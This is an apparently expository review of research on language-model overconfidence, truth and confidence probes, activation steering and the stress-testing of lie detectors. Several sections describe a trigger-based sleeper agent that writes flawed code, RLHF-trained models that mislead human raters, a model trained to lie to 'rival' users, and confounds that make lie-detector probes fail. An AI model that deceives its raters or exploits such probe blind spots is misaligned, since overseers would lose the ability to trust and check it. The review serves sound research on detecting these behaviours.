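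Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the coding model's wrong programs from its activations. They used a method that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The method records a model's activations as it processes "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the position of a new program's activations along that direction serves as a warning score. Building this probe requires no examples of flawed code.

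This score separated flawed programs from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent. But it did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary rewards, even after the researchers added a small neural network and reported the best of many settings.

One plausible reason is that a trigger switched the sleeper agent between two distinct modes, and the probe could detect the switch. The other model had no such switch and may have produced right and wrong programs in much the same way, with no internal sign of error. The result suggests that a detector for deliberate deception may not catch errors that merely look right. The activations may still have held information about correctness, which a probe trained on programs labelled right or wrong might have found.

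### A dispute over the story task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither the story model nor its reward models had the information they needed. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them off after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

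The critics reran the version that used the general reward model, this time with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They then went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

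*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training would lead people to accept more errors, though it doesn't dispute that they accepted more from these particular models.

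The disputed setup is still useful for understanding graders that can't check an answer. As in the Canberra example, a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can only reward other properties, so training will improve those. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness itself in a further run, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

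### A length penalty that raised confidence

Reward models often favour long answers, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues found that this can make a model more overconfident. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a finished chatbot, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. From each score they subtracted λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and they ran each setting four times. These are the average results without a penalty and with the strongest one:

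| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and there was no statistically significant change in how often the model gave in to a user who disagreed with it.

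These measurements show that a length penalty raised stated confidence while making the model less accurate and its confidence less informative. The paper's explanation is that the penalty discourages hedges because they add length, and that reward models already give higher scores to answers without them. At the strongest setting, an eight-token hedge lowers the score by 0.64 points, before any reduction by the reward model. But Lamparth and colleagues inferred this explanation from earlier research on hedges and reward models. They measured stated confidence, so their results don't show that hedges disappeared or that the answers sounded more assertive.

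Other explanations could account for the same figures. A model under pressure to be brief may leave out details or intermediate reasoning that helped it answer correctly and detect its own mistakes. That would lower both accuracy and AUROC without any change in tone. The 15-point fall in trivia accuracy is much larger than the 4-point rise in stated confidence, so the extra overconfidence may come mainly from lost knowledge. Counting hedges separately in right and wrong answers would help decide between these explanations.

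After training without the length penalty, stated confidence, its AUROC and trivia accuracy were the same as at the start. This is evidence against the view that training on any reward model makes a chatbot more confident. It doesn't contradict the control run by Leng and colleagues, in which the reward model graded confidence scores directly. The starting point also differed. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had already been through its developer's training, and earlier preference training may have already produced most of the easy gains from sounding sure.

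Developers could easily miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training, and none of the papers measured how confident the models' answers were after training on the corrected reward.

### Grading by accuracy alone

Confident errors can also arise when graders ignore how an answer sounds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance, for example, scores 0.1 points on average. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits its uncertainty, and developers who choose models by these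 scores will favour guessing.

The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a 10-point rubric, and may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details. In one example of the behaviour, they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

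In this account, some errors come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases, but grading by accuracy alone discourages that.

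Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so "I don't know", which scores 0, is the better reply. At a 75% chance, guessing and saying "I don't know" have the same average score.

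The paper makes an argument about incentives, backed by proofs and a review of benchmarks. It contains no experiment in which researchers changed the grading and trained a model on it. It does reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those results concern answer evidence. Either accuracy-only grading or a biased reward model could have caused the change.

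### Telling the two causes apart

The two explanations predict different changes in wording. Accuracy-only grading discourages "I don't know", but not "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra", because a grader that only checks which city the answer names gives the hedged version the same point as the plain one. A reward model that scores hedges lower would penalise that sentence even though the answer is right. So a fall in refusals suggests accuracy-only grading, while a fall in hedges on otherwise unchanged answers suggests the reward model. The two causes can't be distinguished this way if the grader treats a hedged answer as a refusal, as some AI judges may have done in the 2024 tests.

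Guessing alone can't explain the results of some existing experiments. The model in the story task always had to pick one of two answers, so it couldn't gain by guessing instead of admitting ignorance. In Leng and colleagues' control, the reward came from a reward model rather than an answer key, and stated confidence rose to the maximum with no gain in accuracy over ordinary training. But neither experiment measured tone or tested how much accuracy-only grading contributes to confident errors in chatbots that people use.

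A direct test would train copies of one model on the same open-ended factual questions with different rewards. One copy would get a point for naming the right answer, however it was worded. A second would also lose points for wrong answers, with the confidence target stated in the prompt. A third would train on an ordinary reward model, and a fourth on the same reward model after researchers removed its hedging direction. The researchers would then count each copy's refusals, hedges on right answers and hedges on wrong answers, keeping answer length roughly equal.

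If accuracy-only grading is the main cause, the first copy should refuse less often than the second, and the third and fourth should hedge about equally often. If a preference for confident tone is the main cause, the third copy should hedge much less than the fourth, including on answers it gets right. If both differences appear, their sizes would show which kind of grading is more urgent to fix. Training only on advice and opinion questions would provide a further check. These questions have no answer key, so a lucky guess earns no points, and a loss of hedges would be hard to attribute to accuracy-only grading.

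## Are stated confidence and correctness separate signals inside a model?

Training can raise a model's stated confidence without making the model more accurate. Perhaps nothing in its activations marks the wrong answers, or perhaps something does but the model's confidence ratings don't depend on it. Researchers have tried to find out by fitting one linear probe to correctness and another to stated confidence, then comparing the two. Most of the relevant studies measured confidence ratings the model gave when asked, but two measured tone.

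### Predicting success and judging answers

What a correctness probe can detect depends on whether it reads activations before or after the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of a question, before the models had written anything. They built each probe from the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those for questions it got wrong. Because such a probe reads only the question, it might show that a model is likely to get the capital of Australia wrong, but it can't show whether a given answer, Canberra or Sydney, is right.

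The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions and compared it with the models' own ratings of how likely they were to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%. These are the AUROCs for four of the models on trivia, on naming the country a city belongs to, and on school maths problems:

| Model | Trivia: probe | Trivia: rating | Cities: probe | Cities: rating | Maths: probe | Maths: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
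| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

On factual questions, the activations contained information about success that was mostly missing from the ratings. That advantage disappeared on the maths problems. On simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's ratings predicted success better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84.

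A probe that predicts when a model will fail may be picking up on questions that are hard for almost any model, rather than on the model's assessment of itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with classifiers that saw only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question. On trivia, these classifiers beat the activation probe for five of the six models. The probe usually did better on factual questions from other datasets, so the activations probably hold some information specific to the model. Still, much of what a question-only probe detects may be the type of question.

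A probe that reads a model's activations after an answer can classify the answer itself as right or wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Probes at the last token separated the right answers from the wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. The paper uses "confidence" to mean a model's internal representation of correctness, so these probes don't measure stated confidence.

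They also tested measures based on the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer being true when asked. On TruthfulQA, these had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models compared. But on three more ordinary question sets, the probability Qwen2 7B gave to "true" had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the 0.91 to 0.97 of a simple classifier using activations. So the activations had a clear advantage only on misconceptions, where a model's output may strongly favour the wrong answer. The answers came from the datasets, not the models, so the results may not carry over to errors that a model makes itself. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe detects truth, since such probes can fail once researchers separate truth from properties that usually accompany it.

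### One probe for accuracy and one for ratings

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of stated confidence and correctness in the same models. They mainly studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem. In another, they asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try. In a joint prompt, they asked for both.

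To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model answer each question 50 times and calculated the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, using ridge regression, a type of linear regression that penalises large weights. They fitted a second probe to the stated confidence ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, R², the share of variance a probe explains, reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence on new questions.

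Miao and Ungar measured the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. They concluded that the model probably represents how likely it is to be right separately from its stated confidence. On this view, overconfidence is a "readout failure", in which the activations contain information about correctness but the model doesn't use it when generating a confidence rating.

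Miao and Ungar compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence under the two prompts, using differences of means instead of ridge weights. With the confidence-only prompt, the directions were orthogonal in the early layers and reached a cosine of +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, the cosine was negative throughout and fell to −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets mistaken for a sign of confidence.

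This explanation is doubtful because the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written either. Any interference must therefore come from preparing to solve the problem, not from working through it. The prompt might also have changed which questions received high ratings. If the model gave its highest ratings to questions it usually got wrong, the two differences of means would tend to point in opposite directions for that reason alone. Comparing the ratings with accuracy for each question under both prompts would test this.

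### What near-orthogonal directions show

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. The size of their cosine is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Activations in Qwen2.5 7B have 3,584 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore close to what chance would produce. It rules out the two probes using nearly the same weights, but is little evidence of anything more.

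A cosine of 0 between the two probes' weight vectors doesn't show that their outputs are unrelated. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The accuracy probe uses only the first, with weights (1, 0), and the confidence probe uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). If the two numbers are equal on every question, the probes always give the same output, so their correlation is 1 even though the cosine is 0.

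The reverse can also happen. Take weights of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If the two numbers vary independently and the second varies ten times as much as the first, the outputs of these nearly parallel probes have a correlation of exactly 0. In general, for weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the correlation between the outputs is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. The cosine is the same formula without Σ. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only if every number varies by the same amount and independently of the others, which is unlikely in a real model.

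Cho and colleagues fitted one correctness direction on TruthfulQA and another on HaluEval, a set built to test the detection of invented answers. The absolute cosine between the two directions was only 0.08. Yet when they applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to HaluEval, the AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.18 is far from random, since reversing the probe's output would have given 0.82.

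Both directions were supposed to capture the same property. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that correctness directions from their smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal to one another. Since two directions for correctness can be nearly orthogonal, a similar angle between correctness and stated confidence can't establish that they are different properties. The correctness directions may differ partly because a single dataset gives a poor estimate. When Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets together, the average AUROC on held-out datasets rose from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91 in the five larger models.

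A better test is whether the outputs of the accuracy and confidence probes rise and fall together across questions. An appendix by Miao and Ungar comes close to this. They took five directions for each property and searched for the combinations whose outputs correlated most strongly on new questions. The highest correlation was 0.40 at one layer and 0.23 to 0.36 at most others. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variance, which is at most 16% and usually 5% to 13%.

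They also removed ten accuracy directions from the activations and refitted the confidence probe, which kept 96% to 99% of its R². When they removed ten confidence directions instead, the refitted accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. This is much stronger evidence of separation than the cosine, though the accuracy probe's larger losses at some layers point to a small overlap.

The overlap between accuracy and stated confidence might be larger than measured, because the accuracy probe in this analysis was weak. The part of its R² independent of stated confidence was between 0.17 and 0.28, and the shared part was even smaller. A probe that misses most of the variation in accuracy may also miss some of what accuracy shares with stated confidence.

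The outputs of a perfect accuracy probe and a perfect confidence probe would correlate exactly as much as accuracy and stated confidence do, whatever the angle between the probes' weights. If a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, good probes for the two will therefore have weakly related outputs. This separation reflects the same mismatch already seen in the model's behaviour. The more informative finding is that the activations predict accuracy when stated confidence doesn't.

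### Ratings made after the answer

The models in these experiments gave their ratings before answering. A model that rates a finished answer has more information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied such ratings, mostly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt showed a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

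A language model processes text from left to right, so activations at the line break can reflect the question and answer but not the request for a confidence rating that follows. If those activations already contain a rating, the model must have computed it before processing the request.

Several experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence rating draws on information already present at the line break before it. Adding a direction for high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating. Replacing the activation there with one from a different question that had received a low rating also lowered the rating, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Neither method had this effect when applied at the next token.

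The researchers then blocked some of the information flowing to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. Blocking direct access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking direct access to the line break changed about 21% with a shorter prompt but had no effect with the original one, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens of instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result just after the answer and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

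They also examined what the stored signal represents. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained another 38%. They describe the additional information as a "richer" evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

The ratings were richer than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, but they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The direction does not represent tone, since the answers were only a few tokens long and a check with GPT-4o mini found no hedges in them.

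### Correctness or commitment?

In a later solo paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what the ratings predict. Eight model set-ups answered questions and rated their answers. In a separate step, each model received its answer again, without the rating, and decided whether to give it to a user or abstain by saying "I don't know".

Kumaran found that the ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. However, in the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, another form of answer evidence, the probability a model assigned to its chosen option, had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and on average predicted the decision about equally well. The ratings reached only 0.51 to 0.68 for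 correctness.

A model's ratings can predict its decisions to answer or abstain better than they predict correctness, even if the ratings are honest estimates of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever it would rate an answer below 50%. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but if the estimates are poor, they might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65. The cut-off would produce this gap of 0.35 without any separate signal for commitment.

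Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could predict. What remained still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.77, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In the reverse test, the part of the option probabilities that ratings couldn't predict still predicted both, with a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

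The paper argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would predict neither outcome. That doesn't follow if the decision depends on the same noisy estimate, because an error that raises the rating also makes the model less likely to abstain. The test does show that something unrelated to correctness recurs when the model is given the same question and answer again. The rating and the decision came from separate prompts, so the remainder can't be an accident of how the model wrote its rating.

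That something could be a readiness to commit to the answer, as Kumaran proposes, or a stable mistake about the answer. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and stand by it, even if both responses come from an attempt to judge correctness. In the paper, a subjective estimate can be far from the truth and still count as confidence. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. Under either one, users can learn more from the rating about what the model will do than about whether it is right.

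The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar pattern. Just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt offering the choice to abstain, a probe predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached 0.66. This gap is better evidence of separate signals than the cosine of −0.01 between the probes' weights, which means little by itself. Abstention and correctness were still related, since every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

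The figure of 0.66 also bears on the claim that a model's activations hold more information about correctness than its outputs do. Combining the two kinds of rating with the option probability gave about the same score, so the activations held no more usable information in this test. That agrees with the results of Cho and colleagues on ordinary questions, but not with the trivia results, where question-only probes did much better than ratings. Part of the difference may be that ratings alone are much easier to beat than ratings and probabilities together.

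### Do the two Kumaran papers conflict?

The two papers' findings are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues showed that ratings contain information that token probabilities don't, but they didn't test whether this extra information tracks correctness. Kumaran tested this in the other paper, using harder questions in a multiple-choice format, and found that it mostly doesn't. Both papers locate the relevant signal just after the answer.

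The interpretations are harder to reconcile. The earlier paper presents ratings as "sophisticated self-evaluation", which suggests that the additional information should help a model detect its errors. But if that information mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, or a stable mistake, computing it automatically and storing it doesn't make it reliable. In the later paper, ratings still predicted correctness better than chance overall, and in models that reason step by step they beat answer probabilities in four of the seven possible comparisons. Kumaran notes that the probability of the final answer is a poor measure of uncertainty in these models, because the model has largely settled on an answer while reasoning.

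The steering directions provide further evidence that ratings and answer evidence overlap. In Gemma 4, the directions for stated confidence and option probability had cosines of 0.35 to 0.48, far above chance. In Gemma 3, the cosine was about 0.80. When Kumaran removed the part of Gemma 4's stated-confidence direction that it shared with option probability and steered towards low confidence along the remainder, the model abstained more often. Stated confidence in Gemma 4 therefore has a separate component that can affect decisions. The two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to test separately.

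### Directions for tone

Ji and colleagues computed their direction for tone separately on three datasets of factual questions, using activations at the last token of the question. From the middle layers onwards, the three directions were closely aligned. Adding the direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed from one dataset also changed the tone of answers in the others.

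The correctness directions, by contrast, often differed between datasets. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and labels. But if models represent tone more uniformly than truth, a probe trained on several datasets in which the two are correlated might find tone more easily. Ji and colleagues didn't fit a correctness direction, so their results can't show how close it would be to the tone direction.

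Researchers compared tone with answer evidence, measured as disagreement among repeated answers. The correlation between doubtful wording and disagreement was moderate on average but varied widely. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.71.

Refusals explain part of this variation. If a model says "I don't know" every time, its answers sound very doubtful but agree perfectly with one another, so the measure of answer evidence counts them as certain. This is part of why the correlation was only 0.05 on the dataset where the smaller Llama refused to answer 43% of the questions.

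Refusals are also weak evidence that doubt and predicted failure share a representation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models answered "I don't know" to questions that scored low on the correctness direction, below the questions they attempted and got wrong. The researchers had counted refusals as wrong answers when they computed the direction, so it may have partly learned to detect refusals. But the pattern suggests that a probe trained to predict correctness can end up measuring whether a model will decline to answer.

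In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts, including online comments and persuasive arguments. Activations in layers 5 and 6 best separated texts rated highly assertive from the rest. The highly assertive texts appeared to form two clusters, which the researchers labeled emotional and logical with the help of ChatGPT summaries. Removing the direction for the emotional cluster worsened the model's predictions on many kinds of text, while removing the logical direction mainly affected the logical texts.

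If this result holds up, a single direction may be too simple a description of confident tone, but the evidence is thin. Only 25 texts counted as highly assertive, so each cluster contained a handful of examples. The clusters also came from t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. It is designed to keep neighbours together but doesn't preserve angles, so it can't support the paper's claim that the two components are orthogonal. Training the model on assertiveness ratings may have created the representation that the researchers then found. The study didn't measure correctness, so it can't show whether either component is separate from truth.

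### Steering ratings towards predicted accuracy

If activations predict accuracy better than a model's confidence ratings do, developers could use them to correct the ratings. Miao and Ungar built a method for this. First, the accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of a question and estimates the chance of a correct answer. Then the method steers the model until its stated confidence matches that estimate.

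To find the steering direction, the researchers had the model rate its confidence on each question under 11 versions of the instructions. Some versions told it to assume it was probably wrong, and others told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing ratings of the same question cancels out its difficulty, so the resulting direction represents giving higher or lower ratings and contains little information about when a high rating is justified.

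Steering moved Mistral 7B's average confidence rating on a set of competition maths problems from 65 down to 23 or up to 99. A direction computed on those problems also worked on other subjects, although its effect in Qwen2.5 7B was small. When the researchers steered ratings in the joint prompt, larger changes in confidence also made the solutions less accurate, so they collected ratings and solutions separately in the final method.

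To choose the strength of steering for each question, they tried a range of strengths on a separate set of questions and recorded the average rating that each produced. If the probe estimates a 30% chance of success, the method looks up the strength that gives an average rating of 30. On the maths problems, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5 7B. (The paper describes this as an improvement of four to seven times, but its figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6.)

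These gains are large, but most of them come from the accuracy probe. The probe produces a usable estimate before steering begins, and a developer could display that estimate beside the answer. Steering makes the model write roughly the same number. The method's success therefore shows that the probe is informative and the ratings are easy to control, but not that the model has learned to use its own estimate.

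### Steering tone

Ji and colleagues applied a similar idea to wording. When an answer looked likely to be wrong, they pushed the activations along the tone direction. The strength of the push was the answer's uncertainty, measured by how much repeated answers disagreed, minus the doubt expressed in the wording. For example, a disagreement score of 0.8 and a doubt score of 0.2 would give a strength of 0.6. If the wording already expressed more doubt than the disagreement justified, the method did nothing, so it could add hedges but not remove unnecessary ones.

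After steering, confident errors fell by about 30% on average. The table gives shares of all answers, averaged over three sets of questions. Before steering, every error counted as confident because the models rarely hedged without refusing. The figure for hedged errors after steering is the paper's figure for all errors minus its figure for confident errors.

| Model | Confident errors, before and after | Hedged errors, after | Correct answers, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
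|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4%, 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5%, 46.4% | 19.1%, 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9%, 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3%, 43.4% | 7.8%, 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1%, 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7%, 34.9% | 16.2%, 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7%, 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1%, 62.9% | 6.1%, 10.1% |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most of the drop in confident errors came from refusals. Confident errors fell by 10.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and only 3.4 of those points became hedged errors. In Qwen2.5 7B and the larger Llama, hedged errors accounted for more than half of the drop. The direction therefore controls a range of behavior from mild doubt to refusing to answer. That is useful in a chatbot, but it makes the direction an imprecise tool for studying how a hedge alone affects readers or graders. Correct answers fell only slightly, by at most 2.1 points.

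As a control, the researchers pushed the smaller Llama's activations in random directions on the same suspect answers. The average rate of confident errors fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, more than two-fifths of the reduction achieved with the tone direction. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model when it is likely to be wrong, whatever the direction, though the tone direction clearly did more.

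Both steering methods depend on the signal they steer towards. Miao and Ungar used a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers, so their method could in principle lower the rating of a widespread misconception. Ji and colleagues relied on disagreement between repeated answers. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, their method detects no disagreement and leaves the confident error unchanged.

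## What do truth probes pick up instead of truth?

Probes trained on correctness in one dataset can rank wrong answers above right ones in another. One likely reason is that they have learned a confound, a feature that correlates with truth in the first dataset. Possible confounds include a plain tone, the probability the model assigns to an answer, whether the answer follows instructions, and whether the model would stand by it. Researchers have tested most of these directly, but not tone.

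### When two labels are the same

Suppose every right answer in a probe's training set is plain and every wrong one is hedged. The labels "right" and "plain" are then identical, so fitting a probe to truth gives the same weights as fitting one to tone. Now suppose every right answer in the test set is hedged and every wrong one is plain. If the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.1, it ranks plain answers above hedged ones with an AUROC of 0.9, because the plain answers are the wrong ones. The probe may have learned tone, so the score of 0.1 doesn't show that the model's activations have lost information about which answers are right.

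*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it in a game that doesn't involve tone. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. The answer the game calls for therefore always matches the true bit on ally trials and never matches it on rival trials.

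Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied on every rival trial, then fitted probes to the true bit using activations from just before the model's answer. A probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was still readable from the activations, but the ally-only probe had followed the answer the game called for. A developer who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

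Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In a version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes read the bit perfectly on new ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. But aliasing doesn't always lead a probe to the wrong property. In two other reward-trained models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

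The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of its advantage. Fitting it also required labelled lies, which a developer may not have. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt's text. When Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial still reached 1.000 in the later layers, but none of the models lied reliably in that version.

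### Falsehoods told in character

The same problem affects probes that researchers have proposed as lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, plus a version of one that they adapted for chat. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The system prompt described the character but didn't say how to answer. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said the landing was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

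The study counts an answer as true if it agrees with what the model says by default, as an assistant. The researchers kept only questions where this default answer was consistent and matched the facts. Their results therefore apply to false answers that contradict the model's default answer, not to good-faith mistakes like naming Sydney.

Six of the nine probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama when each answer was placed after the prompt that had produced it. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have reached an AUROC of 1 by detecting the type of prompt, regardless of the answer.

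The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the character prompt, inserting the assistant's true answer into the conversation as though the model had given it in character. This also made other cues favor the false answer, because the true answer was now out of character and less probable. Several probes scored below 0.5.

Inserting an answer the model hadn't written in that context could have caused the drop by itself. To check, the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt instead. Across ten probes, including a new one of their own, the average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.68 after the character prompt and 0.78 in the original arrangement. The character prompt was therefore the more likely cause.

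### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues then built three datasets, each of which set truth against one possible companion.

For likelihood, the prompt described a quiz that awarded points for wrong answers, then showed many rounds in which the assistant answered wrongly. After these rounds, a wrong answer to the next question was more probable than the right one in every example.

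The persona-belief prompt gave the model the role of Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and allowed the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true and false answers were identical except for the number.

In the compliance examples, the prompt specified which brackets to use. When it required square brackets, the right answer to 7 + 6 appeared as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". Other examples required round brackets, so the bracket shape alone did not show whether an answer complied.

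The table gives the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, including the researchers' new one in the last row:

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
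| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of honest and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

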